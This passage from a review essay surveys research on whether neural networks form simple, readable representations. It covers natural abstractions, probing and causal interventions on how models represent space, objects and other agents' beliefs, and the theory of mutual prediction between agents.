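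A commenter objected that if the lowest-level laws are very simple, those laws and the starting state already generate the entire history, so a description of cells or governments can't shorten the shortest program. Ruthenis first replied that high-level structure might compress the starting state, but then conceded the point. A universe needs only one simple moment to have a short description, even if it dissolves into chaos straight afterwards.

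He later suggested a way to repair the argument. If the starting state involves numbers with endless decimal places, and events further in the future depend on ever more distant digits, then a longer history needs a longer description of its start. A description of the high-level structure that eventually appears might be shorter than a list of the digits that lead to it. Ruthenis called this reasoning raw. The commenter replied that, if it were right, it would be surprising that the fundamental laws are so simple.

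The positive case doesn't need this argument, because the argument depends on an observer who can run the laws of physics for the whole universe. Real observers can't do that, so they may need structure that adds nothing to the shortest program, as in the experiments of Finzi and colleagues. The commenter similarly asked whether a measure of complexity with limited memory might favour layered descriptions.

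### Gaps in the mathematics

Chan, Lang and Jenner agree that the universe has good small summaries, but they don't think Wentworth's theorems are significant evidence for most of the hypothesis. Wentworth accepted several of their points.

The most damaging gap concerns the size of the summaries. Wentworth had assumed, from his intuitions about physics, that little information survives over a distance, but in his reply he conceded that this is arguably false in general. Soares found a related problem in another of the early theorems, which shows roughly that if a small summary of the evidence exists, the probabilities take a simple mathematical form. He objected that the theorem assumes small summaries exist without explaining why they do or how to find them. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap" in the theorems. So the claim that the world is simple enough to summarise still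 rests mainly on examples.

Some early results were also limited because they held only for infinitely many variables or at infinite distance. Soares complained that such a theorem could not explain the concept of a window, since there are only finitely many windows. A result about infinite distance would likewise miss the speed of a gear, which matters to someone a few feet away but makes no difference to another galaxy. The 2025 theorem partly addresses this limitation, since it needs only two observations and gives explicit error bounds.

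It still takes the division of the world into parts as given. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a line. If the variables are the two positions, either one reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its midpoint and the displacement from one particle to the other. The displacement doesn't reveal the side, so the side is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physics is local, which strongly favours variables that each describe one small region. One of the critics was not persuaded, since physicists also consider centres of mass reasonable variables. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some division, but reaching that agreement may be a large part of the problem when the two are a person and a network.

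The theorems also don't account for the effort of translation. A mind that stored a concept in a form as unreadable as the encrypted Wikipedia would still share it by their standard. Wentworth fully agreed with this criticism and said it had become his main focus.

Other critics suspect that the approach is circular. Wentworth suggested identifying the concept of a window with whatever an observer could infer about one window from all the others, but Soares pointed out that the observer must already know which things are windows. A commenter on *natural latents the concepts* contrasted theories that start from the fact that dogs are things and work backwards with the history of thermodynamics, which began with the observation that heat moves things and only later arrived at entropy. The commenter preferred the second approach. Numbers are a separate problem, because a rug, a sweater and a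 bottle of water on the floor make three objects, but none of them alone carries any information about "three".

Few experiments have been run, though they could settle more than further proofs. Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that major tests had not appeared almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to run them. Wentworth mentioned some fairly simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has between one and ten full-time researchers.

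### Does the agreement come from the world or from the observers?

Two minds may share a concept because they are alike, rather than because of how the world is. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that shared concepts come almost entirely from similarities between the minds. On this view, two minds will agree if they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. An observer with a black-and-white camera, for example, will not form the concept "blue".

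The main example is a game on a grid of six by six pixels, each black or white. A player moves a cursor, can flip the pixel under it, and scores a point for every pixel that ends up black in the top half or white in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels and play perfectly without any general concept. A program that has to be short will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". If the goal is changed to a white rim around a black square, a short program will use "rim" and "middle" instead, even though its world, senses and limits are the same as before.

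A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that it does not require minds to have similar senses. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, but they formed those concepts as they became more capable. The defender said that the hypothesis doesn't require similar goals either, and that it would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if highly capable minds with different goals failed to converge. The defender expected convergence because a mind could in principle avoid natural abstractions, but would need exponentially more computation or data to do as well. A narrow or weak mind might use only some of them. Another commenter added that if both players shared one board, each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves.

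The game is a poor test of the hypothesis because its world has no structure to summarise. The starting pixels are random, so one pixel gives no information about any other and the only natural latent is trivial. All the concepts therefore have to come from the observer's goals. On a real street, by contrast, the visible half of a car gives a lot of information about the hidden half, whatever the observer's goals are.

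Still, the critic is right that much of the everyday evidence fits both explanations. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have likely meanings in mind. But babies have the same kinds of senses, brains and needs as the adults who teach them. Networks are less like people, and Wentworth and Lorell cite signs that many of them converge too, although people chose their training data.

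Soares is between the two sides. He expects that any definition loose enough to include windows will admit a very large number of natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals will determine which ones it uses. A network that brakes for pedestrians and a network that counts parked cars would then have mostly different concepts. The claim about distinct items adds the testable prediction that where both networks track a car's position, they should track the same quantity rather than slightly different mixtures of position and something else.

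## Do networks represent space in a simple way?

Sutton says people should stop looking for simple ways to think about four things, the first of which is space. Space is the easiest of the four to test, because researchers can usually compare what a network encodes with the true position, such as a city's latitude, the square a disc occupies on a board, or a character's place in a line of text.

### Places on a map

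Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from the Llama-2 language models. They gave the models the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places, one at a time, and recorded the activations at the end of each name. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations for some of the names, and tested the probes on others.

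In the largest model, the linear probes accounted for 91% of the variation in the true coordinates, and more flexible non-linear probes accounted for only slightly more, 93%. The representation is simple in the sense that two directions in activity space are enough to place most of the world's well-known locations. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, the linear probes accounted for only 36%.

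A probe can produce a map that the network doesn't contain. If the network encoded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn from its own training data where each country lies. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes without any places from one country, then tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the percentage of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Guessing would give an error of 50%. Leaving out the country raised the error from 7% to 16%. The probes got the direction of the missing countries roughly right, but not their exact positions. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, since a hierarchy of yes-or-no features for regions might produce the same result.

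They also switched off single neurons that tracked location in a smaller model, which made it worse at predicting words such as "Europe" and the codes for tropical climates. However, they listed only the passages where predictions worsened most, and they did not shift a city's activations along the map directions. In another study, which Iwan Williams describes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), pushing a city's activations away from its correct coordinates made the models significantly worse at naming its country.

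*World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises a different objection, that finding a map in a language model is poor evidence that the model reasons about geography if the map is already present in simple word statistics. Researchers had predicted cities' coordinates years earlier from static word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers computed from which words occur near each other. Gurnee and Tegmark considered those results weak and limited to a few hundred cities, but they did not try static embeddings on their own data. Finding the map is still evidence that the representation is readable. It may be readable because people's writing already arranges places in an orderly way, which *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces to symmetry in the statistics of text.

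Language models may handle newly described relations differently. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found that models stored them mainly as links between pairs of things and combined the links to answer questions, instead of placing everything in one coordinate system. Altering a small set of these links implanted "false memories" that changed the models' answers in predictable ways. A list of links is also a simple representation, but a probe for coordinates could easily miss it.

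### A board that looked non-linear

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Players flip their opponent's discs by trapping a row of them between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves with legal ones. Its training included neither the rules nor a description of the board, but non-linear probes could still recover the colour of the disc on each square from its activations. Linear probes did poorly, so the network's representation of the board seemed complicated.

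*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the complication came from the labels the probes were trained to predict. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were right about 75% of the time at best, compared with 62% for always guessing the most likely colour. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is, were right 99.6% of the time.

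This is because the same black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so the network encodes it with one direction and then another. A weighted sum that indicates "black" on Black's turn therefore indicates "white" on White's turn. A non-linear probe can correct for this by accounting for whose turn it is. Encoding discs as "mine" and "yours" makes sense because a single rule then covers both players' legal moves.

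Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network used this board. In 1,000 unfinished games, they pushed the activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction to change the owner of a disc. If the network used the board, its predictions should then match the legal moves on the altered board. Measured against those moves, the predictions averaged 2.7 errors without the intervention and 0.1 with it, so the network did use the board.

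"Simple" here means that a weighted sum gives the state of each square, once researchers choose the right variable. The board was unreadable only until they found that variable. But the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network increasingly computes the legal moves in a layer before the one where it computes the full board, perhaps because a shortcut is enough when few squares are empty.

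### Counting characters on a line

Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of limited width. To continue such text, a model has to determine whether the next word will fit on the current line. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which doesn't include how many characters each token contains.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, a line can hold 50 characters and already has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. It reaches that decision in five steps:

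1. It counts the characters so far. Attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, find the last line break. Each makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens since then, at about four characters per token, and adjusts it for unusually long or short tokens. The sum of five heads in the first layer is already quite accurate, and heads in the second layer refine it.
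2. It encodes the count as a point on a curve. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisted manifold, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. A straight line would have to be extremely long to keep neighbouring counts apart, while a separate direction for each count would take 150 dimensions.
3. It encodes the line width on a second curve. At each line break, the model counts the characters in the line that has just ended.
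4. It compares the two. An attention head rotates one curve against the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head's response to the last line break is therefore strongest when the current line is nearly full. One head on its own would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, so several heads use different offsets, and their sum gives the number remaining.
5. It checks whether the word fits. The number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a weighted sum can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

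Gurnee and colleagues supported this explanation with causal interventions. Removing the six dimensions of the count seriously worsened the model's predictions only where a line break came next. Replacing the count in the "aluminum" example with the average pattern for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

They also used the explanation to construct an illusion. Some of the counting heads respond to a pair of at-signs, which marks a position in records of changes to computer code. Inserting the pair into the "aluminum" passage, without changing the length of the line, interfered with those heads and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and those with a large effect mostly came from code. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because a vague or mistaken one would have been unlikely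 to suggest such a specific weakness.

Here "simple" means that the model represents each quantity on a curve and compares the curves by rotating them. This was much harder to discover than to describe. Gurnee and colleagues first used probes to look for quantities that the model turned out not to represent cleanly. They made progress only after they used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to get a dictionary of ten million features, ten of which covered different ranges of the character count. Those ten features describe the count correctly but in pieces, and the researchers call the extra effort of understanding such pieces a "complexity tax". They still don't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

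T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in models whose weights are public. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 20% of the line breaks correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64%, a gap that T-Tech suspects comes from differences in training data. The paper used probes but no causal interventions, so its results show that the curves are common but not that these models use them.

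### Good directions from a bad map

The strongest evidence against simple representations of space came from taxi routes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". One network, trained on shortest paths, gave the shortest possible route for 97% of new trips.

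Vafa and colleagues then gave each network pairs of different routes that led to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead. A network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both routes. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the network trained on shortest paths scored 0.10, and another trained on random walks scored 0.50. The researchers drew the map implied by the second network's routes, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They also drew a map from true routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's, and it was much better.

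The problem showed up when the researchers forced detours by replacing the network's chosen turn, at random moments, with the legal turn it rated lowest. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the network trained on shortest paths completed 66% of its trips without an illegal move. At 10%, it completed 6%. The network trained on random walks still completed about half its trips when three quarters of its turns were replaced. Two Othello networks had scored about equally on probes, but the one trained on random games passed the same detour test and the one trained on tournament games failed.

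These tests all concern behaviour. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the network trained on random walks and found an accurate map. Its activations had a direction for each intersection, and from these directions they could correctly identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. A separate "compass" encoded which way the destination lay.

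They tested the map with what they call teleportation. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the direction for its current intersection and added the direction for another intersection that was also one move away but required a different turn. The network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 trials. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it in only 8% of trials when they used directions for random intersections.

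If the map is accurate, something else must cause the bad routes. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network represents 4,516 intersections as directions in a space of a few hundred dimensions, so the directions overlap. Training almost never included long trips with the destination still far away. On such trips, the signal for the current position weakens, and the network can mistake one intersection for another. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of detour trips that succeeded rose from 63% to 72%. The improvement supports their explanation, though more than a quarter of the trips still failed.

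Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still holds for the network trained on shortest paths, which gave the best directions. Only 13% of its intersections were readable by the same standard, and it also represented streets and legal moves poorly, although it did have a compass. Training on shortest paths apparently did little to make it learn the whole map, whereas random walks forced the other network to handle almost any turn. The network trained on random walks represents space simply in the sense that it has a long list of places and an accurate record of how they connect. Latitude and longitude can also be read from that list, but Beckmann and colleagues did not test whether the network uses them.

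### Grid cells

Here, a "simple" representation is one in which the activity of single neurons forms a regular pattern. For example, some neurons in mammals' brains, called grid cells, each fire whenever the animal reaches any point of a regular triangular lattice covering the ground. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) reported similar patterns in artificial networks trained to keep track of their position. This result seemed to support the idea that very different minds arrive at the same representation of space.

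Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), arguing that the lattice depended on modelling choices. Networks in many set-ups learned to track position, but they rarely developed grid cells unless researchers had chosen particular training targets. *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* replied that an earlier mathematical theory had already predicted which set-ups would produce the lattice, and that grid cells appeared in those set-ups and not in the others. Schaeffer and his colleagues answered that the theory describes trained networks only loosely.

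Even if the reply is right, tracking position produces the lattice only under certain constraints. Anyone who uses the artificial networks as evidence about brains, or about minds in general, must therefore show that those constraints apply there too. The lattice may also contribute little to tracking position, even though it is easy to recognise. *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not grid cells...* (2023) reports that a different group of cells kept track of position in simulated agents.

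## Do networks represent objects in a simple way?

Sutton's second example is objects. A network that handles a street scene has to recognise kinds of things, such as cars and pedestrians. It also has to keep each object's properties together, which psychologists call binding. Suppose a red car is moving and a white van is parked. A network that encoded only "red", "white", "car", "van", "moving" and "parked" could not tell this scene from one in which the van is moving and the car is parked.

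### A car detector made of windows and wheels

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied individual neurons and weights in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into categories. One neuron in the second half of the network detects cars by combining the outputs of window and wheel detectors in earlier layers. Its weights make it respond to windows in the upper part of the region it covers and to wheels in the lower part. The network also recognises dog heads in an orderly way, rather than responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Separate pathways detect left-facing and right-facing heads and inhibit each other, and a later neuron responds to heads facing either way.

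The best evidence in *Zoom In* concerns a simpler feature, curves. Olah and his colleagues understood the curve detectors well enough to set all the weights of a replacement by hand, and the replacement behaved much like the original. They also found curve detectors in several other vision networks, though they described their evidence that networks share features as anecdotal.

The car detector becomes harder to follow in the next layer, where InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and they think it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them. But superposition makes single neurons ambiguous. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Sparse autoencoders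 are a later attempt to undo this mixing, though they can split one quantity into pieces, as with the character count.

A network's answer can also depend on things outside the object. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. The test used photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on dirt. CLIP did 15 percentage points better with the usual surroundings. When the researchers replaced the background with plain grey, the gap shrank to about nine points, so the background caused part of it. The rest probably arose because the photographs with unusual surroundings were harder in other ways. A complete explanation of why a network reports a car may therefore have to include the road as well as parts of the car, such as its wheels.

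### Should engineers build objects in?

Some researchers design networks with a separate place for each object, which is the kind of design Sutton advises against. The best-known method, Slot Attention, gives a network a small set of slots, each a list of numbers. The slots compete for parts of the picture over several rounds, with the aim of each describing one object. A decoder can then turn each slot back into pixels so people can see what it contains.

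Rubinstein and colleagues compared slot models with two segmentation networks, which outline the objects in a picture but have no slots. In artificial scenes with 11 to 23 objects, the best slot model's outlines overlapped the true ones by 30% on average, compared with 64% and 70% for the segmentation networks. The gap was smaller on a measure that ignores the background. The best slot models scored 71 on it, and the segmentation networks scored 87 and 85.

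Scale can't be the whole explanation for this result, though it looks like another bitter lesson. One of the segmentation networks was trained on only 151,000 images, while the slot models used encoders trained on over a million. The segmentation networks had an advantage because the objects in their training images were already outlined. The idea of an object came from these labels instead of the architecture, so the result doesn't show that a network will find objects by itself.

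After the objects are separated, the network still has to choose which one to classify. On photographs with randomly swapped backgrounds, CLIP classified 91.9% correctly without outlines. Accuracy rose to 95.2% when the researchers used the correct label to choose which outlined region to classify. When an automatic rule chose the region, accuracy was 88.6%, lower than without outlines.

### Which patches belong together?

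Vision transformers, which have no slots, divide a picture into a grid of small patches and compute a list of activations for each. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), Li, Salehi and colleagues trained probes to predict from these activations whether two patches belong to the same object.

A linear probe is the wrong tool for this. Suppose a network marks the patches of one object with +1 and those of another with −1. A linear probe adds a score for each patch, so a mixed pair always gets a total halfway between the totals of the two kinds of matching pair, and no cut-off can separate it from both. Multiplying the marks solves the problem, because matching pairs give +1 and mixed pairs give −1. Li and his colleagues therefore used a quadratic probe, which computes

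xᵀWy + b,

where x and y are the activations of the two patches, W is a grid of learned weights and b is a learned constant. Attention heads compare patches by a similar multiplication, so the network could use the information in this form.

The quadratic probe was right for 90.2% of pairs on DINOv2-Large, which learned without labels to describe different views of the same picture consistently. Always answering "different" would have been right for 72.6%. The probe was right for 82.9% on CLIP, but for only 76.3% on a network that had learned to fill in missing patches. Training on pictures therefore doesn't always produce representations of objects, even when the architecture is much the same.

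Li and colleagues also tested a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. DINOv2's middle layers distinguished the individual cars, while its later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together. In another test, with four identical cars, three dimensions were enough to separate each car's patches from those of the others. This suggests that the network represents what a patch looks like and adds a compact marker for the individual object it belongs to.

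To see whether the network uses the marker, Li and colleagues shuffled this part of the activations among the patches of each picture. This lowered a score for outlining individual objects from 35.1% to 28.2%. Giving all patches of an object the average marker for that object raised the score to 37.0%. These are causal interventions, but they rely on the probe separating binding cleanly from everything else in the activations. Li and colleagues say that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on such tasks.

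A high average score can also hide a pattern in the errors. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, looked only at pairs of patches from the same object and measured how the probe's estimate changed with the distance d between them. The results fit the curve

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c,

in which the estimate falls over a typical distance λ towards a floor c. For DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2, the average estimate on one set of photographs was 0.69 for the closest pairs and 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The probe correctly joined 97.5% of pairs within the smallest objects, but only 61.6% within the largest.

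The probe also confused two objects of the same class 12 to 13 percentage points more often than two objects of different classes. A simple measure of similarity between the patches' activations gave about half that gap. When Singal compared objects of equal size, the probe did no worse on partly hidden ones. It also grouped parts with the whole, such as the handle of a mug with the mug.

Singal considers the decline with distance largely expected, because neighbouring patches tend to have similar activations, but doesn't claim to know the mechanism. The preprint has a single author and has not yet been replicated, but Singal found the decline with three kinds of probe and in two sets of photographs. If the result is right, these networks encode whether two patches are close together and look like the same kind of thing, which is simpler than a person's idea of an object. That is usually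 enough to identify one car, but it could fail for a long lorry or a row of parked taxis.

### Which item is in which box?

The binding problem arises for a language model whenever a text mentions several things of the same kind. If box A holds the ale and box B holds the jam, the model has to track which box holds which item to answer a question about box B. It can't have learned the answer in training, as it might a fact about the Eiffel Tower, so it must encode these pairings in its activations.

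Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed a very simple mechanism. They studied people and countries instead of boxes, in texts which stated, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. On their account, the model gives each pair a binding ID, and adds a vector (a list of numbers) for that ID to the activations of both members:

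activations for the person = vector for the name + vector for ID k

activations for the country = vector for the country + a matching vector for ID k.

When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country with the same ID.

If this account is right, exchanging the two countries' IDs should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second ID by averaging over 500 examples, then added it to one country's activations and subtracted it from the other's. The model's accuracy on the original text dropped from at least 99% to at most 3%. When they exchanged the IDs of both the people and the countries, so that the two changes cancelled out, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

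The IDs were also partly interchangeable between tasks. When IDs from texts about coloured shapes were inserted into texts with three people and three countries, accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% for IDs from the same task and 33% for guessing. The mechanism worked more reliably in larger models, which is evidence against the common assumption that bigger networks are always harder to understand. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model bound things in another way. Most of their tests also used only two or three pairs.

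Later researchers described the lookup as positional, meaning that the model works out that box B is in the second pair and then retrieves that pair's item. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, on tasks that included items in boxes, and found that positional lookup becomes unreliable in longer lists.

Their main experiment separates three possible mechanisms. Adapted to boxes, it works like this. A first text puts the ale in box A, the jam in box B, the pie in box C and the tea in box D, and asks about box D. A second text lists box B with the ale, box A with the pie, box C with the jam and box D with the tea, and asks about box A. The researchers copy the activations at the end of the second text into the model as it processes the first, just before it fetches its answer. What it answers then depends on what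 those activations encode:

- If they encode a place in the list (the positional mechanism), the model answers "jam", because the second question was about the second pair.
- If they encode the name in the question (the lexical mechanism), it answers "ale", which the first text puts in box A.
- If they encode a pointer to the answer itself (the reflexive mechanism), it answers "pie".

All three mechanisms operated together. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end, but explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from neighbouring groups, which suggests that the mechanism located groups only approximately. Feng and Steinhardt had already found that models confuse binding IDs whose vectors are close together, which may be a sign of the same problem.

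The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensate for this imprecision. Which one matters more depends on word order, because these models read only from left to right. If the ale comes before its box in the text, the activations at "ale" can't contain the name of the box, so the model can't find the ale by looking for that name and has to use a pointer to the ale instead.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each item i in the list a score:

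score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R].

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the places in the list that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that changes with the place in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with the place, so a list of 20 requires 44 fitted numbers. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, the formula scored 0.95 on average, where 1 means perfect agreement with the model's own probabilities. The positional mechanism alone, without blur, scored 0.44, which was worse than giving every item the same probability.

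The explanation grew from one added vector to three mechanisms and 44 numbers as the lists grew from two or three pairs to 20. It still fits on a page and predicts the effects of new interventions well. But it may not be final, because when the researchers put up to 10,000 tokens of filler text between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became more blurred, particularly for the first half of the list. The formula also describes how the model combines three signals, but not how its earlier layers compute them.

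### Hidden and solid objects

People expect an object to go on existing when something hides it (object permanence) and not to pass through other objects (solidity). Psychologists test these expectations in infants by showing them impossible events and measuring whether they look longer. Researchers can test a network that predicts video in a similar way. If it has learned object permanence, its prediction error should jump when a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen lifts to reveal nothing.

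*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that engineers don't need to give networks the core knowledge of objects that some psychologists think infants are born with. Its network, V-JEPA, learned from ordinary videos by predicting its own representation of missing parts, without having to predict every pixel. V-JEPA showed an understanding of intuitive physics in both artificial and real videos, with no training on the tests. This supports Sutton's advice to leave objects out of the design.

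V-JEPA's accuracy varied across conditions and depended on its size, its training videos and the exact prediction task. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper published later that year, questions whether watching videos is enough. Even a network that predicts the ball will reappear might not encode the ball in a form that people can read. Finding out whether it does would take probes and causal interventions.

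## Do networks represent other agents in a simple way?

Sutton's third example, multiple agents, may be the hardest of the four. A kerb stays where it is whatever a car's computer predicts, but a pedestrian at the kerb may be watching the car and guessing whether it will brake. To predict the pedestrian exactly, the computer would have to predict that guess, which depends on what the pedestrian thinks the computer will predict, and so on.

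### The regress of mutual modelling

*Reflective Oracles* (2015) explains why simulation can't solve this problem. If two programs each simulate the other to predict what it will do, neither simulation ever finishes. A perfect method of prediction would lead to a paradox, because someone could write a program that does the opposite of whatever the method predicts it will do, as the sequence in Legg's proof does.

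Game theorists call a version of this difficulty the grain of truth problem. A Bayesian player begins with a list of policies the opponent might be following, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as the game goes on. If a policy starts with a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. The player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if the opponent's actual policy starts with a probability above zero. A theorem from 1993 shows that in an endlessly repeated game, if all players have a grain of truth and respond optimally to their beliefs, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing policy alone.

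The hard part is finding a list that also contains the players' own best responses. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players cooperates or defects in every round. Suppose the list consists of the policies that cooperate until some round t, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these policies is another policy of the same kind, so it is on the list. But if the list also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, it no longer contains the best response. A Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than whatever it predicts, and two players can't each be more powerful than the other.

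Leike and colleagues constructed a list that contains every policy a computer could follow and the relevant best responses. Their players can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" T may consult the oracle too, so the oracle's answers must remain correct after programs have acted on them. For example, a program could use the oracle to check whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the less likely one. Any fixed answer would be false, so the oracle answers at random with equal chances, which makes the program output 1 exactly half the time. The definition allows a random answer because the true probability is exactly p, here one half.

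No ordinary computer can implement such an oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that a program could produce estimates that approach one oracle's answers, but nobody could tell when the estimates were close enough. Their players also do worse if they must learn how the environment works as well as how the others behave. A Bayesian player may avoid an action that it wrongly believes to be disastrous, and so never discover the mistake. Players explore enough to approach an equilibrium if they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and act on it. An extended version, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), adds an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

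These proofs show that mutual prediction is logically possible, but not that it is practical. Javed's claim that two of the largest systems could never model each other was about finite machines, which can't have an oracle. Finite machines have to use partial models of each other, and these models could be simple or complicated depending on what they leave out.

### Who saw what

A partial model might keep track of what another agent believes. Psychologists test whether children can do this with false-belief stories. In one, Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. A child who understands the story knows that Maxi still believes the chocolate is in the blue cupboard. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues gave such stories to two fairly small language models in 2024, and that linear probes could read off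 the character's belief and the true situation separately.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a model uses such information. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The researchers ask what one of the two believes a container holds. If that character couldn't know, the correct answer is "unknown". When the question is what Carla believes about the cup, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model whose weights are public, reaches its answer in four steps:

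1. It labels the items by order. The activations at each character, container and drink encode whether it is the first or second of its kind. Prakash and colleagues call these labels ordering IDs.
2. It stores the labels together. Copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup move to the activations at the word "coffee", which also hold coffee's own ID as the second drink.
3. It uses the question to find the right drink. Copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup also reach the last token of the prompt. Attention heads match them with the copies stored at "coffee" and bring back the ID for "second drink".
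4. It uses that ID to find the word. Attention heads in later layers look for the second drink and fetch "coffee", which the model outputs.

The researchers call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. In each, the model has put one copy of a label next to some information and another where it will need that information, so attention can connect the two. This resembles the pointers other researchers found when models track items in boxes.

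For the most convincing intervention, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story with new drinks, in which Carla came first and filled the cup with tea. They copied the activations at the last token of this story into the model as it processed the original one. When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 tests, so by then the activations contained the word itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the activations at that stage mean "the first drink", since the first drink in the original story is beer.

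Some stories include a sentence saying that Bob can see what Carla does. The model then gives this sentence its own label and uses another lookback to update what Bob knows. Prakash and colleagues suspect that this lookback retrieves Carla's ordering ID, but they have not established this.

The explanation is short and its surprising predictions turned out to be right, but it covers very little. The stories have two characters and two containers, the prompt explains how characters form beliefs, and the researchers intervened only on stories that the model already answered correctly. A smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 72% of the questions correctly when the stories had no sentences about who could see whom, and 31% when they did. Characters who miss an event in these stories have no belief about it, rather than a false one. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same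 mechanism in a benchmark that includes false beliefs, but they call this evidence preliminary.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied texts in which a belief conflicts with the facts, such as Anna believing that a red cup is blue. In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they found a small set of directions that controls the colour in the answer, whether the question is about the belief or the fact. Separate directions, active at the end of the question, select which of the two the model gives. In one model, removing the directions that select the belief reduced accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

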